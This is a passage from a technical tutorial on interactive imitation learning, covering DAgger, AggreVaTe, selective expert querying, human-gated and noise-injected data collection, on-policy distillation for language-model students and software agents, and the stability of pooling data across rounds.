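*Super Tux Kart* is a racing game, and the track used in the experiment floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner saw a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen and steered five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Plain imitation did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. *An Invitation to Imitation* reports that plain imitation failed three to four times per lap. SMILe still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

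Plain imitation likely failed here because of the choice of training states. *An Invitation to Imitation* reports that the policy's error on held-out images was close to its training error, so ordinary overfitting was not the cause. The linear learner was not too simple either, because DAgger succeeded with the same one.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the character runs through randomly generated stages, jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which could simulate the exact result of every action. The learner's only inputs were image features and its own recent actions. Each round added 5,000 labelled states, and the score was the average distance travelled per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. DAgger reached 2,980, or 3,030 when the expert kept a shrinking share of control in the early rounds. SMILe and SEARN did clearly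 better than plain imitation but worse than DAgger at every α the team tried. SEARN was unstable with α = 1, where each new policy fully replaced the old one.

Plain imitation again stopped improving as the data grew, because Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations contained no examples of standing next to one and needing to jump. The methods with repeated rounds all collected such examples because their own policies got stuck. DAgger still covered only about 70% of an average stage. More labels would not necessarily have closed this gap, because the expert had information that the learner never saw.

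In the handwriting task, the learner read about 6,600 words one letter at a time, using its previous prediction to help identify the next letter. The experiment used ten-fold cross-validation. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of the letters right. Plain imitation, which trained with the correct previous letter as an input, got 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the learner's own predictions, got 85.5%. DAgger helped less here than in the games. This fits the explanation that shifted states cause the harm, because the learner's previous prediction supplies only 26 of the 154 inputs and doesn't affect the image of the letter. SEARN with α = 1, which had been unstable in the Mario game, did about as well as DAgger.

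Later work applied DAgger outside games. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes a drone that learned to fly between trees in a dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. In most of its failures, the drone dodged a tree, the tree left the camera's view, and the drone then flew sideways into it while avoiding another. The expert's labels for those moments were presumably right, but a learner that reacts only to the current image cannot follow them, because doing so requires some memory of what the drone has passed.

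### AggreVaTe

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) show how this can go wrong for a car near a cliff. If the expert steers straight once the car has gone over the edge, a policy that drives off the cliff immediately will agree with the expert on almost every later step, so its error rate on the states it visits will be very low.

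Their algorithm AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) labels an action with the expert's cost-to-go, which is the quantity Q(s, a) from the definition of u. Each rollout produces one label:

1. Choose a step t at random.
2. Run the current policy up to step t − 1.
3. Take some action a at step t, perhaps a random one.
4. Let the expert act from step t + 1 to step T, and record the cost.

As in DAgger, the engineer pools the labels from all rounds. The engineer can, for example, use them to train a network to predict the cost of each action in each state, and have the policy take the action with the lowest predicted cost.

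An invented example shows how the two kinds of label can lead to different policies. A car comes over a hill into low sun, and its camera image is the same whether or not a lorry has stopped ahead. The road is clear nine times in ten. The expert can see whether a lorry is there, and brakes only when one is. The penalty is 1 for braking on a clear road, which loses time, and 100 for hitting the lorry. The learner has to choose one action for both cases.

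| Learner's action | Disagrees with the expert | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10% of the time | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Brake | 90% of the time | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

Nine in ten of DAgger's labels are "keep speed" and the rest are "brake", so the policy that fits them best keeps its speed. AggreVaTe's labels give an average cost of 10 for keeping speed and 0.9 for braking, so its policy brakes. This policy disagrees with the expert nine times as often as DAgger's but has less than a tenth of the extra cost. If the camera could show the lorry, both methods would learn to copy the expert and the choice of label would not matter. AggreVaTe's labels are therefore most useful where the learner cannot avoid some mistakes and those mistakes differ widely in cost.

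AggreVaTe's guarantee has the same form as DAgger's, but without u:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_class

Here ε_class is the average extra cost-to-go of the best fixed policy on the pooled data, after enough rounds for the regret to vanish. The factor u is unnecessary because the labels already include the cost of each mistake.

AggreVaTe's cost-to-go labels are value labels, but they do not become stale, because the same expert finishes every rollout. Labels from the first round can therefore stay in the dataset. The original SEARN lets the current policy finish each rollout, so its labels depend on a policy that the next round will change.

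However, the expert's cost-to-go can greatly underestimate the learner's. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road with a cliff on each side and a long, safe road. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so AggreVaTe's labels favour it. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on the short road, the learner takes it and eventually falls, even though it could have driven the long road safely. Labels like SEARN's would show the danger, because they measure what happens when the learner itself continues.

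AggreVaTe also gets only one label from each rollout, while DAgger gets T. For a one-minute drive with 1,200 steps, AggreVaTe needs 1,200 times as many rollouts to collect the same number of labels, though each label contains different information. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and then AggreVaTe to refine it. They prove their results but report no experiments, so the size of the benefit in practice was still unknown.

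### The demands on the expert

All these methods require an expert who can respond in any state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never have entered. How hard this is depends on the task. In the handwriting task, the right letter is already in the training data, whatever the learner has predicted so far, so no new labeling is needed. The planner in the Mario game could label 100,000 states over 20 rounds, but only because it had access to the game's internal state. Osa and colleagues add that simple versions of the SEARN family need to reset the system to an earlier state at every time step and obtain a demonstration from there, so they can't be used on most physical systems.

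Labeling takes a human expert a lot of work. Twenty laps of *Super Tux Kart* contain about 20,000 labels, which at five per second is more than an hour of steering a kart that does not respond. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, report that they could not use DAgger effectively with human experts in their racing game because people found it unintuitive to supply actions while the learner had control. This difficulty may also make the labels less accurate, which DAgger's guarantee does not account for.

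### Querying the expert less often

Many of DAgger's labels add little information. A driving policy, for example, spends most of its time on straight road, where the dataset already has plenty of examples and neighbouring frames are almost identical. Several later methods therefore choose which states to send to the expert.

One common signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of policies trained on the same data. The policies tend to agree on states like those in the dataset and to disagree elsewhere, where the data do not determine the right action. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) combines this "doubt" rule with a "discrepancy" rule, which compares the learner's action with the expert's. It argues from experiments that a fixed limit on discrepancy alone is too cautious in some states and not cautious enough in others. But as Biré and colleagues point out, the discrepancy rule needs the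 expert's action at every step, so the expert may have just as much to do even when the method adds fewer labels to the dataset.

*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses disagreement alone, so the expert isn't needed until the rollout is over. It imitates an ensemble by running a single network 10 or 25 times on each state, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. The expert then labels only the states on which the outputs vary most. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, this method matched DAgger with 10% of the labels, although neither reached the expert's level. In a car-racing game, labelling the 20% of states with the most varied outputs produced a successful policy in all five runs, compared with two in five for a random 20%. At 40%, random selection also succeeded in every run. So part of the saving comes from skipping near-duplicate frames, which doesn't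 require an ensemble.

In another test, Haridas and colleagues began with no data and used disagreement to choose every state to label. After 50 rounds, they had 746 examples, which were enough to train a successful driver from scratch, while their usual starting set of 1,139 demonstrations was not. This approach reduced the number of labels but not the number of rollouts, because it took five times as many rounds as their other experiments.

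Relying on disagreement within the ensemble can lead to too few queries or too many. If all the policies choose the same wrong action, the expert never sees the state, and the learner goes on making the same mistake. Haridas and colleagues observed such confident wrong predictions and suspect they explain why 30 of the 50 rounds in the test without starting data failed in similar ways. Policies can also disagree when several actions are equally good. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, some policies may go left and others right, however much data they have. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) argues that this leads to unnecessary queries.

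An alternative is to ignore the actions and measure how unfamiliar the state is. Biré and colleagues do this with two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other trains on the labelled states to predict the first network's outputs. The predictions are good for familiar states and poor for new ones, so a large error brings in the expert, who then drives until the error has stayed low for a set number of steps. With a trained program as the expert, this method needed 368 handovers in a racing game, against 2,785 for EnsembleDAgger and 3,437 for LazyDAgger, which also compares actions. All three completed about 94–95% of their laps. On HalfCheetah, however, LazyDAgger needed only 312 handovers and Biré and colleagues' method needed 708. Every method collected the same number of expert actions in each round, so these figures compare only how often the expert was interrupted.

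Firouzkouhi and colleagues use a simpler measure of unfamiliarity, the distance from a state to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the labelled data. If this distance is above a threshold, their method, CRSAIL, sends the state to the expert after the rollout ends. They set the threshold so that 93–95% of the first policy's states exceed it. The expert therefore labels nearly every state at the start, and the share falls as the labelled data covers more states. They keep the threshold fixed because resetting it for each new policy would hold the query rate roughly constant.

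They compared CRSAIL with DAgger, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, which also uses an ensemble but adjusts its threshold to a target rate of queries. The tasks were balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm and hopping on one leg. The table gives the number of labels each method used as a percentage of DAgger's. The "whole run" rows are the team's own totals. The "to expert level" rows count only the labels used before the policy first reached 95% of the expert's reward, averaged over the five starting dataset sizes the team tried and excluding runs that never reached that level.

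| Task | Labels counted | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Whole run | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Pendulum | To expert level | 34% | 16% | 11% |
| Robot arm | Whole run | 54% | 65% | 28% |
| Robot arm | To expert level | 61% | 181% | 45% |
| Hopping | Whole run | 86% | 28% | 37% |
| Hopping | To expert level | 57% | 41% | 63% |

CRSAIL saves far fewer labels relative to DAgger when labels are counted only until the policy reaches expert level. On the pendulum, DAgger used about 15,500 labels per run but had reached expert level after about 2,300. Much of the apparent saving comes from labels DAgger collected after that point, which an engineer could avoid by testing the policy after each round and stopping when it is good enough. The remaining saving is large for the pendulum and moderate for the other two tasks. No method was best on all three. Firouzkouhi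 and colleagues expected hopping to be hard for CRSAIL because the expert often falls, so familiar states are not always safe. The state in all three tasks is described by 23 numbers or fewer, and distances between camera images would probably be a poorer guide to whether a state is familiar.

Choosing which states to label also affects DAgger's guarantee, which concerns the average loss over all the states a policy visits. Labels on a random sample of those states estimate that average correctly, but labels on the most disputed or least familiar ones do not, and low training error on them is weak evidence of low error on the states the expert never saw. An engineer can check by having the expert also label a small random sample of the skipped states in each round. If the learner is wrong on 10 of 200, its error rate on skipped states is about 5%, and the selection rule is missing mistakes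 that more rounds of the same rule may not find.

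## Deciding who acts while the data are collected

The states that get labeled depend on who controls the rollout. In the simplest version of DAgger, the learner takes every action after the first round. An engineer can also divide control between the learner and the expert, which changes the states in the dataset, the effort needed to collect them and the quality of the labels.

| Who acts | States covered | Main cost | When the labels are poor |
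|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | The expert's own path | Demonstrations | Usually right, but recoveries are missing |
| Learner only | The learner's own path | Failed and unsafe rollouts | The learner is weak, or a person has to steer without effect |
| Random switch at each step | A mixture, with more of the learner's states as the expert's share falls | An expert on call at every step | A person has control only part of the time |
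| Learner first, expert to finish | The learner's early states and the expert's recoveries from them | A long expert run in every rollout | The expert cannot repair the start, or continues its mistakes |
| Person takes over when needed | Recoveries from states the person considers unsafe | Constant attention | The person reacts late |
| Expert with added noise | A band around the expert's path | Slightly worse demonstrations | The noise disturbs the person |

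With random switching, the expert acts at each step with probability β and the learner acts otherwise. The expert labels every state, whoever acts, and the engineer lowers β from round to round. Even a moderate β keeps the learner from straying far, because the chance that it takes the next k actions in a row is (1 − β)ᵏ. For ten actions, that is about one in 1,000 with β = 0.5 and about one in three with β = 0.1. A mistake that takes ten steps to develop will therefore be almost absent from the data until β is small.

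### When the expert is a person

People steer by seeing how the car responds and adjusting. They lose that feedback when the learner has control, so random switching repeatedly interrupts it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that part-time control feels like a delay in the steering. People tend to overcorrect when controls are slow, and those overcorrections become labels in the dataset. Switching can also make a car unstable even if the learner and the person would each drive it steadily alone.

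Their method, human-gated DAgger, lets the person decide when to switch:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the learner drive while the person watches.
3. When the person judges the situation unsafe, they take over, bring the car back to a safe state and return control.
4. Record labels only while the person is driving.
5. Add the labels to the dataset, retrain and repeat.

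Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres. All the methods began with a policy trained on 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger with random switching, which became erratic in the later rounds. By then the person's share of control under DAgger had fallen from 85% to 44%. Kelly and colleagues suspect the person's labels had got worse, but did not measure label quality directly.

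Kelly and colleagues also tested each method in a real car among simulated obstacles for about a kilometre. Plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither. Two incidents are too few to show a difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues treat the road test only as a sign that HG-DAgger deserves further trials.

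HG-DAgger collects no labels for the moments before the person takes over, when the learner is making its mistake. The new labels therefore show how to get out of trouble but not how to stay out of it. The learner also gets no correction for faults that the person tolerates. The person has to watch all the time, even when the car is driving well, and Kelly and colleagues rule out tasks where people cannot spot danger and react quickly.

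The takeovers can also be used to estimate which states are dangerous. Kelly and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks and recorded how much their outputs differed each time the person stepped in. They averaged the last quarter of these readings to get a danger threshold. When the car started in states above the threshold, it collided 12 times as often per metre as when it started below, and left the road 20 times as often. EnsembleDAgger needs a threshold of this kind but includes no method for choosing it.

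### Adding noise to the expert's actions

The expert can also keep control throughout while the engineer adds noise to the expert's actions and records the intended actions. If a driver steers straight and the software adds two degrees to the left, the car drifts and the driver has to correct it. The dataset then contains recoveries even though the learner never drove.

The right amount of noise depends on how large the learner's errors are. DART, a method by Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, estimates this from the data:

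1. Collect some demonstrations and train a policy on them.
2. On demonstrations held out from training, measure the differences between the learner's actions and the expert's.
3. Set the noise to have the same covariance as those differences, meaning the same typical size in each direction, and scale it up if the learner is likely to err more on its own states.
4. Collect more demonstrations with this noise, retrain on all the data and repeat.

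On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART performed about as well as DAgger. On the most complex, a humanoid, it took a third of DAgger's computing time because it retrained the policy less often. The noise reduced the expert's reward during collection by only 5%, whereas the reward from DAgger's rollouts was over 80% lower than the expert's. On a real robot, that difference could mean many fewer falls. Noise that was equal in every direction, rather than fitted to the learner's errors, performed poorly.

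Four people then taught a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. After 40 demonstrations each, plain imitation succeeded 49% of the time. DART succeeded 79% of the time with three times the measured noise variance and 72% with six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher setting may have added too much noise for the people to handle. The figures are consistent with 80 trials per setting. If that is the number, the gap between 79% and 72% is about five or six grasps and could easily be chance. DART's gain over plain imitation is much larger. Laskey and colleagues did not run DAgger on this task, so the experiment does not show whether people give better labels with DART than with DAgger.

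DART adds noise of the same size in every state, so it can miss mistakes that depend on the situation. If the learner always cuts one particular bend, the noise will only occasionally push the car that way at that bend. Laskey and colleagues' theory also assumes that the noise does not change what the expert intends to do, which is doubtful when the expert is a person rather than a program.

### Learner-only rollouts with a language model as teacher

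A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its state is the text so far and its action is the next token. If the expert is a larger model, labeling every token of the learner's answer takes little compute, and there is no human expert who might get confused. This is called on-policy distillation, and the expert and learner are usually called the teacher and student.

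Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it once and calculates the probability it would have given each token. The training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the signal is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +0.2. The negative of this signal, averaged over text the student wrote, is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two models predict identically.

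The team first trained a student with 8 billion parameters (8B) on 400,000 problems with solutions written by a larger model. It scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. The team estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written solutions would take about 2 million problems and 9 to 30 times as much additional computing. The higher figure includes the computing used to write the solutions. Both figures extend a trend well beyond the data. The team was trying to reproduce results from the makers of the Qwen3 models, who had raised a student from 55.0% to 74.4% with 1,800 hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning from a similar start reached 67.6% and took 17,920 hours.

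Thinking Machines began with teacher-written solutions because reverse KL is calculated on tokens the student generates, so it can make good tokens more common but cannot teach the student tokens it never generates. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that, for this kind of distillation to work, the models should reason in compatible ways and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student, not just higher scores.

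In an example from Thinking Machines, the student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and did the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the tokens where the student began to go wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it. A label after a mistake may therefore favour continuing the mistake.

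### The cold-start problem

Learner-only rollouts are least useful when the learner is weak. Suppose a model trying to fix a bug opens the wrong file on its third turn and, 40 turns later, has edited several unrelated files. A perfect expert could still pick the best next action, but the rollout would probably fail anyway. The costs Q(s, a) are then almost equal for every action a, so the label makes little difference. A competent learner would never reach this state, so even a correct label for it has little use later. Because of this cold-start problem, Kelly and colleagues train a first policy by plain imitation.

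The expert's label may also be wrong. If the expert is a trained model, it learned mostly from other states, and its error rate can rise in the learner's states just as a reward model's can. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having two teachers complete unfinished solutions written by weaker students, and scored them by the share of competition problems they answered correctly. The team then retrained each teacher by reinforcement learning to finish such solutions correctly, and repeated the test.

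| Teacher | No student text | First 50% by the student | First 90% by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 61.0% | 28.9% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, retrained | 54.4% | 49.9% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 46.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, retrained | 49.1% | 43.4% | 43.8% |

The original scores alone do not show why the teachers did worse. A half-finished wrong solution may be harder to complete than a problem started from scratch, and the experiment did not test the teachers on their own unfinished solutions for comparison. The scores after retraining help explain the result. When continuing from 90% of a student's solution, the retrained Qwen teacher scored 25 points higher than the original, although it had become worse at solving problems from the start. Many of those states were therefore recoverable, but the original teacher failed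 to recover from them.

Students' average accuracy also rose when their teachers were retrained, from 31.5% to 35.3% with the Qwen teacher and from 30.2% to 33.2% with the DeepSeek teacher. Distillation from the original DeepSeek teacher had improved the student by only 0.6 points. Teachers that received the same amount of extra training on complete problems produced weaker students, so the choice of starting states mattered as well as the amount of training.

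Other tests also show the damage growing along the rollout. In *O²PD* (2026), a teacher's success on school and competition mathematics fell as the student's part of the solution got longer, while the student's success rose when it continued from the teacher's text. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline in the teacher's completions of failed student attempts, and proposes training on all of a successful attempt but only the opening of a failed one.

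*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes two ways a teacher can go wrong when it predicts from text the student has written. If the student's reasoning is mistaken, the teacher's predictions are split between continuing it and backtracking. If the student is stuck repeating itself, the teacher may also predict more repetition, so its predictions match the student's and provide no correction.

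*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second failure can matter. The untrained 4B student averaged 21.7% on three mathematics tests. Plain on-policy distillation raised this to 25.8%, although the student got slightly worse on the two harder tests. Training on the teacher's own answers gave 33.1%. On-policy distillation reached 38.9% when the team added a rule that penalised faults such as continuing to write after the final answer. Most of the shortfall came from a habit that the teacher's labels did not correct but a simple rule could detect.

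Low divergence from the teacher is not enough to show that training is working. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a student trained only on problems it was failing, with no supervised training first. Its divergence from the teacher fell during training, and so did its accuracy on new problems. The student may have been learning to agree with the teacher about how to continue wrong solutions.

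### Learner first, expert to finish

An expert that takes over partway through a rollout can demonstrate a complete recovery. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, apply this to agents that fix software bugs. On each turn, the agent writes its reasoning and a command, such as opening a file or running a test. The student acts for a random number of turns between 0 and 30, and then the expert finishes the task without being told that another model began it. In one rollout, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, and the expert then found and fixed it.

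This resembles AggreVaTe's rollouts, but the student learns to copy the expert's actions and does not use their cost as a label. Letting the expert finish has a practical advantage over ordinary DAgger, because the engineer can run the program's tests at the end and discard rollouts that fail. Discarding them also removes evidence about the worst starts, which the expert is least likely to rescue.

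The team tested a 32B student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The student had already trained on 2,000 rollouts from its expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert rollouts | 36.0% |
| 961 expert rollouts and 961 expert corrections | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert rollouts and 961 expert corrections | 40.0% |

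The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of rollouts, and the mixture solved 20 more problems. A 7B student, with a weaker expert, improved from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of problems.

These results depend on careful filtering. The student trained only on the expert's turns. When the 32B model also trained on its own turns, it solved just 31.8%, which cancelled nearly all the benefit. Lauffer and colleagues also removed rollouts that contained loops, such as three identical commands or 20 file-reading commands in a row. Such rollouts made up only 8% of the 7B student's data, but when they were included, it solved 11%, less than before the extra training. All the rollouts had passed the tests, so passing did not guarantee good labels. The harmful loops were presumably in the expert's turns, since the student did not train on its own, and they may be another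 case of a teacher continuing what a student began.

The best time to switch is less clear. Models trained on corrections that began in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of problems. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that later switches help more, but the best and worst of these models differ by only eight problems out of 500. Their measurements of drift give a better reason to include later switches, because the difference between student and expert histories rose sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and continued to grow. The team collected corrections using a fixed student and note that the corrections will match its behaviour less well as it trains. Further rounds of collection would address this.

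### Random switching for software agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of deciding who acts, on the same kind of task. The students have 4B and 8B parameters, and the expert is a 30B coding model. In the main method, the student or the expert is chosen at random to act on each turn, and the expert labels every turn. Each of the five rounds collects rollouts on 512 tasks and keeps the rollouts that end with a valid submission. In a second method, the student acts first and the expert finishes.

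The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved. It covers 466 of the 500, because the other 34 would not run in the team's software.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised training on expert rollouts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation (student acts alone) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
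| Student first, expert to finish | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random switch at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Random switching beat on-policy distillation by 18 problems with the 4B student and 17 with the 8B student. The methods rank in the same order at both sizes, so chance is a less likely explanation. Random switching also came first on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, where it scored 17% with the 4B student and 19% with the 8B student. On-policy distillation scored 16% with both.

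However, the methods compared differ in more than who acts. On-policy distillation adjusts the probabilities of the student's own tokens, while both mixed methods train the student to write the expert's action. The supervised student had only 684 expert rollouts, all of which passed the tests, while random switching collected up to 2,560 rollouts before filtering. On-policy distillation started from the untrained student, without the supervised stage that Thinking Machines recommends. Random switching includes such a stage, because the expert takes every turn in its first round, and that round alone could account for part of its lead.

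The expert's share of turns also stays high in the experiments, falling from 100% to 80% and then staying at 60% for the last three rounds, although the method's description has it falling towards zero. At 60%, the student takes five turns in a row only about 1% of the time. The data therefore contain many small departures from the expert's path but few long runs under the student's control.

Even so, the students stayed close to the expert when they acted alone. Li, Qiang and colleagues ran the 4B student on 100 tasks at several points in training and measured its reverse KL divergence from the expert in the states it reached. With supervised training, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With either mixed method, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The later rise under supervised training is consistent with covariate shift, in which the student reaches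 states that the expert's rollouts did not cover.

Li, Qiang and colleagues connect this rise to a fall in the number of problems solved, from 20 to 19 on a fixed set of 100. A difference of one problem is almost no evidence that performance fell. The divergence measurement is more informative about drift, but *Correcting or Continuing?* shows that it cannot replace a count of problems solved.

The clearest sign of a cold start appears early in training. After about 3,000 samples, random switching solved 20 of the same 100 problems and on-policy distillation solved 13. The divergence was about 0.126 under on-policy distillation, while both mixed methods had already reached 0.10.

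Random switching needs the expert to respond on every turn, including the turns the student takes, which could be expensive with a large expert. But it needs only the expert's text, while on-policy distillation needs the expert's token probabilities, which the makers of many commercial models do not provide.

### Reducing the expert's share to zero

In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let the teacher take some of the turns and apply on-policy distillation to the student's turns. The teacher takes every turn at first, and its share falls smoothly to zero over the first 80% of training. The rest of training is ordinary on-policy distillation. The team tested students of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on text-based household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The average success rate was 25.5% higher in relative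 terms than with on-policy distillation throughout, and 32.8% higher for the smallest student. The larger gain for the smallest student fits the cold-start explanation, because smaller students are more likely to reach hopeless states.

The other evidence from Li, Zheng and colleagues is harder to interpret. The teacher assigned lower probability to the student's words with each turn, and this pattern barely changed between training steps 100 and 200. They take this as a sign that the teacher's labels had become unreliable. But a good teacher should also assign low probability to a student's foolish actions, and its labels would then be useful. Having the teacher finish the task, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did, tests its reliability more directly.

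Their schedule ends at zero, while the one used by Li, Qiang and colleagues ends at 60%. The two teams used different tasks and losses, so their results do not show which schedule is better. An engineer could compare the schedules by giving both students the same supervised start, loss and amount of data.

Shorter rollouts are another way to limit early drift. *TCOD* (2026) lets the student act for only a few turns at first and raises the limit as training proceeds. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), the student takes one turn from a point in a saved teacher rollout, and the teacher labels that turn. This method needs no live environment while the student trains. Most of the practice comes from early turns, where the two models' states differ least. The method helped most when the student was much weaker than the teacher. However, the student never faces the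 later results of its own actions, and the saved rollouts limit what it can learn.

When the student is strong enough to act alone, the engineer can also choose the points from which it tries again. Chen and colleagues return to points where the student was uncertain or disagreed with the teacher, and have it continue several times from each. With the rule against faulty endings in place, this method averaged 44.4% on the three mathematics tests, against 39.1% for seven separate attempts per problem. Because the branches share their openings, the student had to generate 19% and 31% less text on two agent tasks. For an agent, though, the engineer must be able to restore the environment to each branching point.

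## Deciding what data to keep and which round's policy to use

After 20 rounds, an engineer has 20 policies and a large pool of labelled data. DAgger's guarantee covers the best of those policies, but many people use the last one because it has trained on the most data. This would be sound if all the data came from one fixed distribution, but each batch comes from a different policy, so the quality of the last policy depends on how much the data distribution shifts when the policy changes.

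### A problem in which every round makes the policy worse

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows this with a two-step problem. The system starts in state 0. The learner's first action, a₁, moves it to state s₂ = θa₁, where θ is a fixed property of the system. The learner's second action, a₂, incurs a loss of (s₂ − a₂)². The expert always chooses an action equal to the current state, so its loss is zero. The learner cannot react to the state and takes the same action, x, both times. Its policy is therefore a single number x with a loss of (θ − 1)²x², which is zero when x = 0.

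A policy x reaches the state θx, where the expert's action is also θx. Cheng and Boots train with AggreVaTe, whose labels ignore the first step here because the expert can make up for any first action at no cost. The next policy is then the number that best fits the second-step labels of all rounds so far, which is θ times the average of all earlier policies:

xₙ₊₁ = θ × (x₁ + ... + xₙ) / n

The table compares this with training on the latest round only, starting from x₁ = 1.

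| θ | Data used | Policy in rounds 1–4 | Cost in rounds 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All rounds | 1, 10, 55, 220 | 81; 8,100; 245,025; 3,920,400 |
| 10 | Latest round | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 81; 8,100; 810,000; 81,000,000 |
| 0.5 | All rounds | 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 | 0.25; 0.063; 0.035; 0.024 |
| 0.5 | Latest round | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.25; 0.063; 0.016; 0.004 |
| −2 | All rounds | 1, −2, 1, 0 | 9; 36; 9; 0 |
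| −2 | Latest round | 1, −2, 4, −8 | 9; 36; 144; 576 |

With θ = 10, the cost grows more than 48,000-fold in three rounds, even though every label is correct and a perfect policy, x = 0, is available. The first policy in the sequence is therefore the best. The learner never chooses x = 0 because that policy fits only the data it would collect itself. In state 10, for example, the expert's action is 10, so x = 0 has a squared error of 100. DAgger-style guarantees still hold, but they are useless here because no single number comes close to fitting labels of 10, 100 and 550.

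A negative θ produces overshoot. With θ = −2, training on one policy's data gives a policy on the other side of zero and twice as far away, so training on only the latest round produces ever wider swings. With pooling, which averages the two sides, performance drops in round two, recovers in round three and is perfect in round four. Recovery can take much longer. With θ = −10, the pooled sequence is 1, −10, 45, −120, 210, −252, after which it shrinks and reaches 0 in round 12. For the first six rounds, the scores look much like those of a runaway policy. The direction of the policy's changes distinguishes the two cases, because it reverses every round when the policy overshoots and stays the same when it runs away.

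Pooling therefore fixes overshoot but only slows runaway growth. With θ = 10, the tenth policy is 48,620 with pooled data and a billion with only the latest round's data. Pooling also slows a loop that would have settled anyway. With θ = 0.5, the tenth policy is 0.19 with pooled data and 0.002 with only the latest round's. The labels in these examples contain no noise. If they did, discarding old rounds would also discard correct examples that help average out the errors.

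### The stability constant

Cheng and Boots generalise θ to problems with many parameters. Their stability constant is the ratio of two quantities:

stability constant = β / α

The numerator, β, is the sensitivity of the training gradient to the policy that collected the data, meaning the most that the gradient, evaluated at a fixed policy, can change when the collecting policy's parameters move by one unit. The denominator, α, is the curvature of the loss, meaning the least that the gradient can change when the parameters being trained move by one unit. In the two-step problem, the loss of x on data from policy y is (θy − x)². Its gradient in x changes by 2|θ| when y moves by 1 and by 2 when x moves by 1, so the ratio is |θ|.

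The ratio β/α limits how far the best fit can move when the collecting policy changes. At the best fit to one policy's data, the gradient is zero. If the collecting policy moves a distance d, the gradient at that point changes by at most βd. Because the loss has curvature α, the best fit moves at most βd/α to bring the gradient back to zero. If β/α is below 1, the best fit therefore moves less than the policy did.

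For pooled data, Cheng and Boots prove a bound on the last policy. Writing θ for the stability constant from here on, the extra cost per step of the policy in round N is at most

ε_local + (a constant) × N^(2θ − 2)

Here ε_local is a limit on the extra cost of the best available policy on the states of any one policy. This is a weaker demand than DAgger's, which needs a single policy that fits the data of all rounds together. The proof follows Sₙ, the average distance between the nth policy and all earlier ones:

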